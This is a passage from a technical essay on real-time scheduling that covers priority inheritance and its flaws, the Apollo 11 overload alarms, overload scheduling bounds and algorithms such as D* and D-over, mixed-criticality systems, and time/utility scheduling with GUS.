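- Task 3: 1/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 = 1

All three tasks barely meet their deadlines. Under basic inheritance, task 1 might wait for a critical section in each of the other two tasks. If each section lasted 1 unit, task 1 would need 1 unit to run and 2 to wait, which is more than its period of 2. The ceiling protocol's unnecessary waits are worth accepting for these tasks because they prevent a missed deadline.

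The formula is conservative, as Liu and Layland's original was. In another of Sha and colleagues' examples, the tasks use 95.2% of the processor before any waiting is counted, which exceeds the formula's limit, but a direct count of the work shows that they still meet their deadlines. Task 2, for instance, has a period of 150, runs for 40 and can wait for up to 30. Task 1 runs twice in that period, for 40 each time, so the total is 80 + 40 + 30 = 150, and task 2 just meets its deadline.

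### The wrong rule for giving priority back

The published rules contain a mistake about when inheritance should end. Yodaiken (2004), in *Against priority inheritance*, pointed out that returning to the priority a task had on entering a critical section can discard a priority that it still needs:

1. The low task takes lock A, and then takes lock B while still holding A.
2. The high task preempts it, requests A and has to wait. The low task inherits its priority.
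3. The low task releases B and returns to the priority it had when it took B, which was its own low priority.
4. A medium task preempts the low task, which still holds A.

The high task again waits for medium tasks that don't use the lock, for as long as they keep arriving. This breaks the proof of the min(n, m) limit, which relies on the claim that a lower-priority task can delay the high task only from inside a critical section. Sha and colleagues describe the drop in priority in a footnote and remark that the task still holds the outer lock, but they did not see that this could bring back the original problem. Their ceiling protocol uses the same rule for restoring priority, so it needs the same repair.

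The repair is to work out the low task's priority afresh each time it releases a lock:

current priority = the highest of the task's own priority and the priorities of all tasks still waiting for it, directly or through other tasks

In step 3, the high task is still waiting for A, so the low task keeps the high priority until it releases A.

In *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct* (2019), Zhang, Urban and Wu proved a version with this repair correct using Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Yodaiken had already found the fault by ordinary reasoning, but checking the proof in Isabelle ensured that a gap of this kind could not go unnoticed. The full proof contains about 600 lemmas.

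Their theorem concerns the task with the highest priority at some moment. Until a task of higher priority appears, the processor runs either that task or one that already held or was waiting for a lock at that moment. New medium-priority tasks therefore can't prolong the wait. The theorem restricts which tasks can cause a delay, while Sha and colleagues' limit counts critical sections. It also covers tasks that release their locks in any order, whereas Sha and colleagues required any two critical sections to be either nested or separate. The theorem assumes that programmers prevent deadlock, and it applies only to a single processor.

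The mistake spread well beyond the original paper. *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct* lists five textbooks that give a faulty rule, and in Roitzsch's slides a task also returns to the priority it had when it took the lock. The opposite error is also possible. According to Yodaiken, VxWorks at first let a task keep its highest inherited priority until it had released all its locks. A low-priority task could then keep running ahead of more urgent tasks after it had released the lock that a higher-priority task was waiting for.

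### The case against inheritance

Yodaiken's company, FSMLabs, produced RTLinux, a real-time version of Linux whose core did not include priority inheritance. He considers the faulty rule a symptom of a larger problem. He thinks inheritance is "incompatible with reliable real-time system design" because programmers who use it are tempted to skip analyzing which tasks share which resources.

Part of his case is that chains of locks can make a task wait for the combined length of many critical sections, and that adding one apparently unrelated task can connect two chains. Inheritance itself also takes time, because the system has to stop the high-priority task, raise the priority of the low-priority one, restart that task and later switch back. He argues that if the critical section only adds an item to a queue, it is quicker to forbid preemption until the section finishes.

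Another objection is that inheritance works only when the system can tell which task to speed up. Suppose the high task is waiting for a lock that the low task holds, and the low task is waiting for data from a pipe. Several tasks may be able to write to the pipe, and the system often can't tell which of them will. The high priority therefore goes to the low task, which can't use it, while medium tasks delay the task that could supply the data. Locks that many tasks can hold at once for reading cause similar trouble. According to an account Yodaiken cites, Solaris, another operating system, raised the priority of only the first reader. If that reader finished early, the others continued at low priority and still blocked the task waiting to write.

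He would rather remove the conflict. If five tasks read sensor data, a program could have ten buffers and let each reader hold at most one, so the task producing the data always finds a usable buffer. For longer jobs, a single server task could own the data and answer requests in order of priority.

Locke, who worked for TimeSys, a company that sold a version of Linux with inheritance, replied to an earlier version of Yodaiken's paper in 2002. He accepted most of the technical points and agreed that the best locking is no locking, but he accused Yodaiken of attacking a straw man, an engineer who uses inheritance blindly for everything. He also noted that inheritance can add no overhead when no task is waiting, while the simple ceiling method changes a task's priority twice every time it uses a lock.

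Locke's most striking evidence is a test on a heavily loaded computer. Turning on inheritance in the kernel, the core of the operating system, cut the largest timing error of a regularly repeating task from 76,492 microseconds to 52. This is strong evidence that inheritance can be far better than ignoring inversion. Locke didn't test the redesigns that Yodaiken recommends, so we can't conclude from this result whether inheritance is better than they are.

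In his 2005 blog post *Priority Inheritance*, Yodaiken complains that Locke's call for a proper implementation evades the issue, because proper implementations are themselves "fragile, expensive, and unreliable". He also quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as saying that "Friends don't let friends use priority inheritance".

Linux nevertheless adopted priority inheritance, with restrictions. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Lightweight PI-futexes*, only one task may own an inheriting lock, and only that task may release it. These restrictions make it clear which task should inherit priority, but they leave pipes and shared reading locks without protection. In a defence of the method that Yodaiken (2006) quotes, Paul McKenney says that inheritance works "reasonably well for exclusive locks" and is simple to use, though slower to respond than a careful hand-made design.

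Zhang and colleagues partly answer the complaint about overhead. They show that when a task starts waiting, the system needs to update priorities only along the chain of tasks ahead of it, and can stop at the first task whose priority doesn't change. They used these results to add inheritance to a small teaching system, but did not verify the code.

The better choice depends largely on how much the designer can know. If a team knows every lock and every task that uses it, Yodaiken's advice seems right, and the team can use ceilings or avoid sharing altogether. But a team may not know about every lock, as JPL's engineers found with Pathfinder. Inheritance is valuable in such cases because it responds when a task has to wait, even if nobody foresaw the wait.

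### A place in the queue

In the timed example, the low task runs at the high task's priority from 4 to 6 milliseconds, then returns to its own priority when it releases the lock. Its last millisecond of work doesn't need the lock, so it still runs after everything else, as it would without inheritance. If the high task stops waiting before the lock is released, perhaps because a timer runs out, the low task should lose the inherited priority at once.

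Inheriting a higher priority doesn't make the low task's own work more valuable. Finishing the critical section is urgent because the high task can't continue until then, but the rest of the low task matters no more than before. A scheduler that treated the inherited priority as a measure of value would favour the whole low task, including the work that the high task doesn't need. Priority inheritance also differs from passing importance from a goal to its subgoals, because the low task isn't working towards the high task's goal and only holds something the high task needs.

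## What to drop when there is too much to do: the overload studies of 1991 and 1995

Priority inheritance and priority ceilings can't resolve a true overload, which requires deciding what to leave undone. A famous overload occurred on 20 July 1969 in the computer that guided Apollo 11's lunar module down to the Moon.

### Five alarms above the Moon

Don Eyles, who helped write the landing software at MIT, gives a detailed account in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004). The computer always ran the ready job with the highest priority. Every two seconds, a short task read the accelerometers and scheduled a long job called SERVICER, which worked out the module's position, calculated the guidance, throttle and attitude commands, and updated the displays. The landing depended on SERVICER, yet it had the lowest priority. It was by far the longest job, and the others needed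 only short turns.

During the descent, an electrical mismatch in the interface of a different radar, meant for the later rendezvous in orbit, flooded the computer with meaningless signals. Counting them took about 13% of its time. The landing software normally left at least that much to spare, but Buzz Aldrin had asked for an extra display, which cut the margin to 10% or less. This left the computer short by at least 3% of its time, or 0.06 seconds in every two-second cycle. SERVICER had the lowest priority, so it didn't finish before its next copy started. Each unfinished copy kept its memory. When the memory ran out, the computer raised a 1201 or 1202 alarm and restarted its software.

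The restart happened to reduce the load. MIT's programmers had designed it mainly for hardware faults, by marking points from which each vital job could resume. After a restart, only the newest copy of SERVICER resumed. The older copies disappeared, as did Aldrin's display, which the programmers had not protected. They had in effect recorded importance separately from priority, since they protected SERVICER even though it had the lowest priority.

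Peter Adler, a colleague of Eyles, also recalls in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (Adler, 1998) that the computer "restarted the important stuff". He remembers the surplus jobs as ones for processing radar data, while Eyles says they were unfinished copies of SERVICER. Eyles's version fits the events better because it explains why the early alarms came when Aldrin's display was on.

Later in the descent, restarting was no longer enough. The software had begun extra calculations that let the crew move the landing site, and the essential work alone left a margin of less than 10%. Three more alarms followed within about 40 seconds. Each restart cleared the queue, but there was no lower-priority work left to drop. Neil Armstrong then took over control of the module's attitude, which left the computer with fewer calculations to do, and he landed without another alarm.

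### The domino effect

Earliest deadline first (EDF) meets every deadline when that is possible, but it can miss most of them when there is too much work. Suppose four jobs are ready at hour 0. Each needs 4 hours, and they are due at hours 4, 7, 10 and 13. EDF finishes them at hours 4, 8, 12 and 16, so only the first is on time.

Abandoning each job at its deadline doesn't help. The second job then runs from hour 4 to 7, the third from 7 to 10 and the fourth from 10 to 13. Each gets 3 of the 4 hours it needs, so EDF spends 9 hours on three jobs and finishes none of them. If it had dropped the second job at the start, it would have finished the other three at hours 4, 8 and 12, all on time.

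One task that misses its deadline can make all the later ones miss theirs, which Buttazzo, Spuri and Sensini (1995) call the domino effect in *Value vs. Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions*. EDF is prone to it because it gives the highest priority to the task closest to its deadline, and in an overload that task may no longer be able to finish in time.

A scheduler can detect an overload in advance if it knows how long each job will take. Buttazzo, in *Handling Overload Conditions in Real-Time Systems*, gives a formula for the load at time t. For each deadline d, add up the remaining work due by d and divide it by the time left:

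load(t) = the largest value, over all deadlines d, of (work due by d) / (d − t)

In the example, the four ratios at time 0 are 4/4, 8/7, 12/10 and 16/13. The largest is 1.23, so the jobs don't fit. Without the second job, the ratios are 4/4, 8/10 and 12/13. None exceeds 1, so the remaining jobs fit.

Under fixed priorities, a task that runs longer than planned can delay only the tasks ranked below it, while under EDF it can delay every other task. But fixed priorities can also starve the lowest-ranked task of processor time. Buttazzo gives an example of three tasks with running times of 2, 3 and 2 and periods of 4, 6 and 8, which together need 125% of the processor's time. Under rate-monotonic priorities, the task with the longest period never runs, however valuable it is.

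In a 1986 thesis, Douglass Locke proposed a scheduler called Best Effort, which follows EDF until it detects an overload and then abandons the tasks with the lowest value density, which is a task's value divided by the processing time it still needs. Koren (1993), in *Competitive On-Line Scheduling for Overloaded Real-Time Systems*, reports that Best Effort did as well as or better than other schedulers in most of Locke's tests. But it did very badly in some unusual situations.

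### The cost of not knowing what comes next

*On-line Scheduling in the Presence of Overload* (Baruah, Koren and colleagues, 1991) examined how much value any scheduler could guarantee during an overload. In its model, the scheduler knows nothing about a task until it arrives, and then learns its exact running time, value and deadline. The scheduler earns a task's value only if it finishes the task by the deadline. It can switch between tasks without penalty.

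They compared a scheduler that has no knowledge of future tasks with a clairvoyant one, which knows every task from the start. A scheduler's competitive factor is the fraction of the clairvoyant scheduler's total value that it is guaranteed to achieve for any sequence of tasks. They proved that this factor cannot exceed 1/4 for any scheduler without knowledge of the future, even if each task's value equals its running time.

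In the proof, an adversary watches the scheduler and invents tasks to exploit its choices. The adversary first releases a big task that must start at once to finish on time. While the scheduler works on it, the adversary releases tiny tasks, one after another, that also have to start at once. Just before the big task is finished, the adversary releases another big task that must start immediately. The scheduler can finish the first big task or switch to the new one, but not both.

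If the scheduler finishes its current big task, the adversary stops. A clairvoyant scheduler would have run the tiny tasks all along and then the new big task. If the scheduler switches to the new big task, it has earned nothing so far, and the adversary repeats the process. If it turns to the tiny tasks, the adversary stops sending them, and the scheduler has given up a big task for almost no value.

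Four big tasks of 1, 2, 3 and 3 hours are enough to hold any scheduler to one third:

| Big task the scheduler finishes | Its earnings | Clairvoyant scheduler's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 from tiny tasks + 2 = 3 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 3 from tiny tasks + 3 = 6 |
| 3 hours (the earlier one) | 3 | 6 from tiny tasks + 3 = 9 |
| 3 hours (the last one) | 3 | 6 from tiny tasks + 3 = 9 |

To hold the scheduler to a fraction 1/c, the adversary chooses the length of each new big task by this rule:

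next length = c × (latest length) − (sum of all lengths so far)

The clairvoyant scheduler then earns c times what the scheduler earns by finishing the latest task. The adversary can stop once the rule gives a next length of zero or less, because the last task is then also worth at most 1/c of the total. With c = 3, this happens after tasks of length 1, 2, 3 and 3.

The limit of 1/4 follows from the rule for the lengths. If Sᵢ is the sum of the first i lengths, the rule becomes Sᵢ₊₁ = c(Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁). Its solutions depend on the equation x² − cx + c = 0, which has real roots only if c is at least 4. For smaller c, the solution oscillates, so the lengths eventually stop being positive and the adversary succeeds. With c = 4, the lengths are 1, 3, 8, 20, 48 and keep growing. A scheduler that always switches to the newest task then earns more than half the total, whenever the adversary stops. The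 adversary can therefore push the guarantee arbitrarily close to 1/4, but this construction can't push it lower.

The limit falls further when some tasks are worth more per hour than others. If the highest value density is k times the lowest, no scheduler can guarantee more than

1 / (1 + √k)²

With k = 4, this is 1/9, or about 11%. With k = 10, it is about 5.8%, although Baruah and colleagues print 0.028 by mistake. If k has no upper limit, no scheduler can guarantee any fixed fraction. Large differences in importance lower the guarantee because they let the adversary offer much better tasks just after the scheduler has committed itself.

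Even a slight overload can greatly reduce the value a scheduler obtains in the worst case. Suppose that the tasks arriving and falling due within any interval never need more running time than b times the interval's length. When b is at most 1, EDF obtains the full value. As soon as b exceeds 1, the limit on what a scheduler can guarantee drops to 0.385, and by b = 2 it has fallen to 0.25. These figures again assume that each task's value equals its running time.

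Buttazzo and colleagues say that the 1/4 limit has "only a theoretical validity", because it requires the harsh assumptions that no task has any time to spare, that tasks can be arbitrarily short, and that the overload can last for any finite time. It also requires an adversary that chooses each task in response to the scheduler, which the weather or a power plant doesn't do. The limit therefore applies to the value a designer can guarantee and doesn't predict how much a scheduler will typically earn.

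The worst case still matters because overloads often come from emergencies. Baruah and colleagues give the example of an overheating nuclear plant that suddenly needs many control actions. If its computer stops or runs unimportant tasks, they write, "it has become part of the emergency". Such a plant could plausibly face a burst of urgent tasks with no time to spare, even without an adversary.

### D* and D-over

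Baruah and colleagues also designed D*, a scheduler with a guarantee. It follows EDF until a waiting task reaches its latest start time, the last moment at which it can start and still finish on time. If the running task has time to spare, D* lets the waiting task go first. Otherwise it must drop one of them. It switches to the waiting task only if that task is worth more than the running task and all the tasks already dropped in such switches since D* last finished a task, combined.

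Including the abandoned tasks keeps D* from switching through a long series of tasks, each only slightly better than the last, without finishing any. D* completes every task whose deadline falls outside an overloaded period. If each task's value equals its running time, D* earns at least one fifth of the length of each overloaded period. Koren points out that D* still guarantees no fixed fraction of what a clairvoyant scheduler would earn.

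Baruah and colleagues compared D* with Locke's scheduler in simulations. The two did about equally well in most settings, but D* did far better when ten short tasks repeatedly arrived together with one long task of 100 time units. With short tasks of 5 units, D* earned 68.7% of the total value and Locke's scheduler earned 3.3%. One short task per burst would earn about 3.3%, so Locke's scheduler seems to have dropped the long task each time and then failed to finish most of the short ones too.

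Koren and Dennis Shasha later designed D-over, which reaches the limit of 1/(1 + √k)² and still earns the full value of all tasks when there is no overload. It also starts by following EDF. When a waiting task reaches its latest start time, D-over adds up the value of the running task and of those it has interrupted but still plans to finish. If the waiting task is worth more than 1 + √k times this sum, D-over switches to it, and otherwise abandons it.

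In an example of the rule from Koren's thesis, each task's value equals its running time, so k = 1 and a waiting task must be worth more than twice the work it would displace.

| Task | Arrives | Running time and value | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 26 | 34 |
| C | 1 | 20 | 24 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| F | 4 | 1 | 5 |

At time 4, task C has to start or fail. Tasks A, D and E are in progress and are worth 13 together. C is worth 20, less than twice 13, so D-over abandons C and then finishes F and E. At time 8, B has to start or fail. Only A and D are now in progress, worth 11 together. B is worth 26, more than twice 11, so D-over switches to B and finishes it at time 34. D-over earns 29 in total, which is 85% of the 34 a clairvoyant scheduler would earn by finishing A, B and E. D-over guarantees only 25%.

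D-over compares total values, while Locke's scheduler compares value densities. Koren explains the difference with the adversary's tiny tasks. They can have a high value density, but a scheduler that pursues them earns very little and may lose a long task worth far more. Value density measures how quickly a scheduler would earn value while working on a task, but not whether there will be enough such tasks to fill the time freed by dropping the long one.

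### Twelve schedulers compared

Buttazzo and colleagues wanted to know how schedulers perform when tasks arrive at random. They combined four ways of ranking tasks with three ways of handling an overload, and simulated all twelve schedulers. The four rankings were:

- deadline: the task with the nearest deadline runs first, as in EDF
- value: the most valuable task runs first
- value density: the task with the most value per unit of remaining work runs first
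- mixture: a weighted sum of value and nearness of deadline decides, with equal weights, because these did best at almost every load in a preliminary test

A "plain" scheduler accepts every task. A "guaranteed" scheduler runs an admission test whenever a task arrives, predicting the schedule by assuming that every task takes its longest possible time. If any task would be late, it rejects the new one, however valuable it is. A "robust" scheduler makes the same prediction but rejects the least valuable task whose removal ends the overload. It keeps rejected tasks in reserve and, whenever a task finishes early, tries to readmit the most valuable of them.

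Each simulation had 100 tasks and lasted 300,000 time units, and each point on the graphs was an average of 100 simulations. Each task had a longest running time of 50 to 350 units and had 150 to 1,850 units to spare before its deadline. The nominal load, calculated from the longest running times, ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. Actual running times were random and averaged half the longest, so the processor became overloaded only at a nominal load of about 2.

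They measured what share of the total value each scheduler earned on two sets of tasks. In the first, values were random between 150 and 1,850. In the second, each task's value was proportional to the time between its arrival and its deadline, so the most valuable tasks tended to be the least urgent. The second set is harder because a scheduler that puts urgent tasks first is likely to lose the valuable ones.

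| Ranking | Plain | Guaranteed | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Best at low load, poor in overload | Best at every load | Best at almost every load |
| Value | Declined gradually with random values | Worse than plain | Close to the others |
| Value density | Best in heavy overload | Worse than plain | Slightly the best above a nominal load of 3 |
| Mixture | Better than value alone with random values | Worse than plain | Close to the others |

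Without an admission test, the value obtained under EDF dropped sharply as the nominal load approached 2. The other three rankings obtained more than 95% of the value at low loads, slightly less than under EDF, but the value fell more slowly as the load rose. Value density did best in heavy overloads, and its results varied less with the task set than those of value or the mixture.

The admission test reversed this order. EDF became the best ranking at every load, while every ranking that uses value did worse with the test than without it. Without the test, a scheduler that ranks by value already drops unimportant tasks in an overload, because they wait at the back of the queue until their deadlines pass. The test selects more crudely and may reject the most valuable task because it arrived last.

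With these rankings, the test can also reject a task when there is no real overload. In the earlier example, a 1-hour alert is due in 2 hours and a 6-hour report is due in 10. A scheduler that ranks by value plans to run the report first, predicts that the alert will be late, and rejects whichever arrived second. A scheduler that ranks by deadline predicts that both will finish on time and accepts both.

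This probably also explains why the robust version of EDF did best at most loads. It uses value to decide which tasks to accept and deadlines to decide their order, as the best plan for the alert, the invoice and the report did. Ordering the accepted tasks by value instead would have no benefit and might lead the scheduler to reject tasks unnecessarily.

Another experiment held the nominal load at 3 and varied how much of their allotted time the tasks used. When tasks used almost all of it, both kinds of admission test helped EDF considerably. When they used less than about 30%, the processor was no longer overloaded, and guaranteed EDF did worse than plain EDF because it kept rejecting tasks that would have finished on time. Robust EDF avoided this loss by readmitting them. For value density, the robust version recovered what the simpler test had lost but did only about as well as the plain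 version.

The four robust schedulers performed similarly, so the study gives stronger evidence for rejecting tasks by value and readmitting them than for any one ranking. The study also leaves out shared locks and treats each simulated task as worth either its full value or nothing, whereas many real tasks lose value gradually.

The rule of rejecting one task at a time isn't always best, either. Suppose four tasks are due in 8 hours: two worth 5 that need 1 hour each, one worth 50 that needs 2 hours, and one worth 100 that needs 6. Together they need 10 hours. The rule drops the task worth 50, because it is the least valuable task whose removal ends the overload. Dropping the two tasks worth 5 would free the same 2 hours and lose only 10 in value.

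Locks also make it harder to drop a task that has already started. Buttazzo warns that aborting a task inside a critical section may leave the shared data inconsistent. He prefers to let a task that overruns continue at a lower priority. That is safer for the data, but a task that still holds a lock will need priority inheritance to avoid delaying more important tasks.

Buttazzo also recommends reserving a fixed share of the processor for each task whose running time is unpredictable. If such a task then runs too long, it delays only itself. But reserving too little slows the task down, and reserving too much wastes capacity.

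### Safety levels on aircraft

The 1995 study adds up the values of tasks, so many small tasks can outweigh a large one. Aircraft engineers don't accept that trade for flight control. DO-178B, a safety standard for aircraft software, instead assigns each task a criticality level. An error in a level A task might cause the loss of the aircraft, while an error in a level D task might at worst cause inconvenience.

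Steve Vestal, an engineer at Honeywell, brought these levels into scheduling theory in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007). The paper starts from the fact that engineers rarely know a task's longest running time exactly. For an unimportant task, they may use the longest time they saw in ordinary tests. For a critical one, they design special tests or count processor instructions, which tends to give a longer, safer figure. Vestal therefore allows each task several longest running times, one for each level of confidence. To check whether a task will meet its deadlines, the engineer uses the figures that match that task's level.

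The most urgent task may then have to wait for a less urgent one. In Vestal's example, task 1 has level B and a period of 2. It takes 1 unit of time by the level B estimate, but 2 by the stricter level A estimate. Task 2 has level A and a period of 4, and takes 1 unit by either estimate. Each task is due at the end of its period.

If task 1 goes first because its deadline is nearer, a level A check of task 2 must count task 1 as using 2 units out of every 2, which leaves no time for task 2. If task 2 goes first, it finishes after 1 unit. Task 1 needs only a level B check, so it waits 1 unit, runs for 1 and finishes exactly on time.

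The more critical task should not always go first. Burns and Davis (2022), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review of research since Vestal's paper, give an example much like the alert and the report. A low-criticality job takes 1 unit of time and is due at 2. A high-criticality job takes G units and is due at G + 1. Both meet their deadlines if the small job goes first. If the critical job goes first, the processor would have to be (G + 1)/2 times as fast for the small job to meet its deadline. With G = 100, it would have to be about 50 times as fast.

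Vestal instead used a method by Neil Audsley that gives the lowest rank to any one task that would meet its deadlines there, then repeats this for each higher rank. Criticality affects the result through the running times used to check the deadlines, and Vestal used it directly only to break ties.

Vestal tested the idea on data from three real avionics systems by calculating how much longer all the tasks could run before one failed its check. Using the separate running times raised this limit by 11% for one system and 2% for each of the other two. Splitting long critical tasks into short slices, so that they could rank higher, raised the gains for those two to 42% and 59%. Audsley's method added nothing beyond ranking by deadline in these systems. Vestal called the results suggestive but not conclusive, because the systems' developers had not collected the data for this purpose and he had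 to guess which running time belonged to each level of confidence.

### Whether to abandon the less critical work

Many later schemes use two levels of criticality, high and low, and two modes. The system starts in normal mode, in which every task should meet its deadlines. If a task runs longer than its normal limit, the system switches to emergency mode. In the standard version, it then drops all low-criticality tasks to guarantee that the high-criticality ones meet their deadlines.

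Burns and Davis report that practising engineers object to this. Low-criticality tasks are still critical to some degree, so the system should keep providing some of their service if it can. A system that runs for a long time should also be able to return to normal.

Defenders of the model reply that the switch should never happen in a well-built system. It is a theoretical possibility that lets engineers prove the critical tasks are safe without reserving time for every task's most pessimistic estimate. For this reason, Burns and Davis think the objections are partly misplaced, but they accept that the objections matter in less critical applications, such as some in cars, where overruns may actually occur.

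They separate two uses of Vestal's model. In verification, engineers have to show that high-criticality tasks will meet their deadlines in all circumstances, and may not need to promise anything about the others. In operation, the system should preserve as much work as it can when something goes wrong. Verification only requires a limit on how much the less critical tasks can interfere, so the system doesn't have to drop them all after a tiny overrun.

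Burns and Davis list several gentler responses. The system can let low-criticality jobs finish if they have already started, lower their priorities, run them less often, guarantee only some of them, give them less processing time, or move them to another processor. If it still has to abandon some, it can do so in a planned order. One scheme offsets an overrun with the time saved when other tasks run for less time than expected or not at all. In simulations, this returned the system to normal much sooner than waiting for the processor to become idle.

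The objectors seem right about how a system should behave in operation. An overrun of a few milliseconds is no reason to abandon every low-criticality task for good, and the gentler responses can keep the same guarantee for the critical tasks if engineers include the remaining work in their checks. These responses make the checks harder, which is a real drawback when a regulator has to approve the system. Research continued after 2022, and the final edition of *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2026) covers publications up to the end of 2025.

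Planning the order in which to drop tasks requires another fact about each one, so some researchers give tasks an importance level as well as a criticality level. Criticality determines how strictly engineers must verify a task, while importance determines how long the system should try to keep it running when it can't run everything. Critical tasks are usually important too, but a task can have low criticality and high importance. Aldrin's display may have been such a task. The computer could land without it, so the programmers left it unprotected. But it showed the difference between the landing radar's altitude reading and the computer's own estimate, and the crew and mission control had to check that difference before they let the computer use the radar.

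## Time/utility functions: one curve for urgency and importance

Under a deadline, finishing a task has full value up to one moment and none afterwards. Much work loses its value more gradually. A parent who reaches the school ten minutes late can still collect the child, though the wait has done some harm. In 1975 the computer scientist E. Douglas Jensen proposed replacing the deadline with a curve that gives the value of finishing a task at each possible time. Engineers now call this curve a time/utility function.

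According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, a page on Jensen's website, the idea began with a radar in North Dakota that belonged to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system. The radar performed poorly for its cost, largely because of its scheduling. Jensen's team at Honeywell ran simulations that suggested the curves could improve it significantly, but the radar never used the method. The page attributes this to Safeguard's closure in 1976, whereas Jensen (2004), in *Application QoS Based Time-Critical Machine-to-Machine Resource Management in BM/C2 Systems*, mentions a concern that the improved radar might violate SALT II, an arms-control treaty. The simulation results remain classified, so the public evidence for the curves comes from later work.

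### Height and shape

The horizontal axis shows when a task finishes, and the vertical axis shows what finishing at that time is worth. As *Utility Accrual Real-Time Scheduling Under Variable Cost Functions* explains, a deadline's position along the horizontal axis expresses urgency, while the height of the curve expresses importance. Four shapes cover many ordinary goals:

- A **step** stays level until the deadline and then drops to zero. An example is submitting a bid that the client will accept until noon.
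- A **slope** falls from the start, so the task should finish as soon as possible. An example is repairing a shop's website, where every minute of delay loses sales.
- A **peak** rises to a best moment and falls afterwards. An example is taking bread out of the oven.
- A **flat line** never falls. An example is sorting old photographs, which is worth as much next month as today.

The flat line has height but no urgency. It lets a scheduler compare tasks that have a time limit with tasks that have none.

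Urgency and importance can also change separately while a task is under way. Jensen describes an experimental air-defence system in which a computer sends course corrections to an interceptor chasing an incoming missile. As the two get closer, each correction has to arrive sooner, and a late one loses value faster. As the incoming missile nears the coast, the whole curve rises, because stopping it matters more.

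The curve shows urgency and importance separately, but the value lost to a delay depends on both. Suppose two tasks, one initially worth 100 and the other 10, each lose a tenth of their initial value every hour. An hour's delay reduces the first task's value by 10 and the second's by 1.

*Time/Utility Functions*, another page on Jensen's website, allows a curve to stay above zero after the deadline, or to fall below zero if finishing late does harm. It also interprets a rising line as a task that produces more the longer it runs, such as a search. That interpretation needs care, because the curve depends only on when the task finishes. A search that sat idle for an hour before starting would score higher than an equally long search that started at once.

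Jensen argues that priority numbers are harder to maintain than time constraints, because a programmer can't choose one number without knowing all the others. This is certainly true when the time constraints are deadlines, but only partly true when they are curves, because the curves' heights have to share a common scale.

### From Locke to Clark

A utility accrual scheduler tries to maximise the total worth of the tasks it finishes:

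total utility = U₁(f₁) + U₂(f₂) + … + Uₙ(fₙ)

Here fᵢ is the time at which task i finishes, and Uᵢ is its curve. If every curve is a step and all the tasks can meet their deadlines, EDF achieves the highest possible total. If the curves slope downward, the order matters even when there is plenty of time. Suppose two tasks take an hour each, and one loses 2 points an hour while the other loses 10. Doing the steeper one first saves 8 points, whatever their deadlines.

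Two of Jensen's doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University designed schedulers for such curves. Douglas Locke's Best Effort scheduler dropped tasks with low value density in an overload. It accepted almost any curve that eventually turned downwards, and it allowed for uncertain running times. Baruah and colleagues note that users could influence which tasks it dropped. However, it did not account for locks.

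Raymond Clark's 1990 scheduler, DASA, handled tasks that depend on one another. It rated each task together with everything it had to wait for, and ran the tasks that fit, earliest deadline first. According to Jensen's website, DASA did better than Locke's scheduler in most cases, but it accepted only step curves and needed to know the tasks' timing in advance.

### How GUS chooses a chain

Li, Wu and colleagues, in *A Utility Accrual Scheduling Algorithm for Real-Time Activities With Mutual Exclusion Resource Constraints*, combined the two abilities. Their Generic Utility Scheduling algorithm, GUS, accepts curves of any shape and tasks that share locks. Finding the best possible schedule for such tasks is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so GUS uses a shortcut. Whenever a task arrives, finishes, requests or releases a lock, or reaches the end of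 its curve, GUS takes these steps:

1. For each task, it finds what the task is waiting for. If another task holds the lock, GUS checks whether that task is waiting for a lock too, and follows the chain to its end.
2. It adds up the time the chain needs. Each lock-holder runs only until it releases the lock, and the task that needs the lock then runs until it finishes.
3. It looks up the utility of every task that would finish, at the time it would finish.
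4. It divides the chain's total utility by its total time, and runs the chain with the highest result.

The result of the division is the chain's potential utility density, a measure that GUS takes from Clark. It extends value density from single tasks to chains. When Buttazzo and colleagues compared schedulers without an admission test, value density performed best in heavy overloads.

Suppose an agent has three goals at minute 0. A backup holds the lock on a database and needs it for 1 more minute. It then has 3 minutes of other work, and it is worth 8 whenever it finishes. A fraud check needs the database for 3 minutes and is worth 80 if it finishes by minute 6, when a payment goes out. A newsletter takes 8 minutes, doesn't need the database, and is worth 40 if it finishes by minute 20.

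| Chain | Time | Utility | Utility per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Newsletter | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| First minute of the backup, then the fraud check | 1 + 3 = 4 | 80 | 20 |

GUS runs the backup for a minute, then the fraud check, which finishes at minute 4. It runs the newsletter next, because the newsletter has a density of 5, against about 2.7 for the rest of the backup. All three goals succeed, for a total of 128. If a scheduler rated each task alone, the fraud check couldn't run yet and the newsletter would rate higher than the backup. The scheduler would run the newsletter until minute 8 and miss the fraud check, for a total of 48.

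So GUS runs the lock-holder early without a rule for priority inheritance. The backup is still worth 8, and it goes first only for the minute that the fraud check depends on. When one task needs another's results, GUS treats those results as a lock that the other task releases when it finishes, so it can handle subgoals as well as lock-holders.

GUS can also abort a task that holds a lock. Suppose stopping the backup and cleaning up takes half a minute. The chain then needs 3.5 minutes instead of 4, and its density rises from 20 to about 22.9, so GUS aborts the backup. This is a mistake here, because the fraud check would have been on time anyway and the agent loses the 8 points for the backup.

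If a task can't safely stop, the programmer sets its abort time to infinity. Suppose the backup is such a task and needs the lock for another 10 minutes. The fraud check can't finish before minute 13, so its chain would yield no utility, and GUS runs the newsletter. Basic priority inheritance would keep the backup ahead of the newsletter while the fraud check waited, even though the check was certain to be late. GUS can make this better decision only if each task states, when it requests a lock, how long it will hold it.

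GUS doesn't prevent deadlock. When one occurs, it aborts whichever of the deadlocked tasks would have earned the least utility per unit of time.

### How well the schedulers did

Li and colleagues first gave the schedulers random sets of nine tasks, few enough that a computer could find the best order by trying them all. With curves of random shape, GUS earned over 80% of the utility that exhaustive search did, unless the overload was heavy. With step curves and no locks, GUS and DASA did about equally well, and both did better than the other schedulers. With locks, DASA did better than GUS, but by no more than 10% even with an overload and five shared resources.

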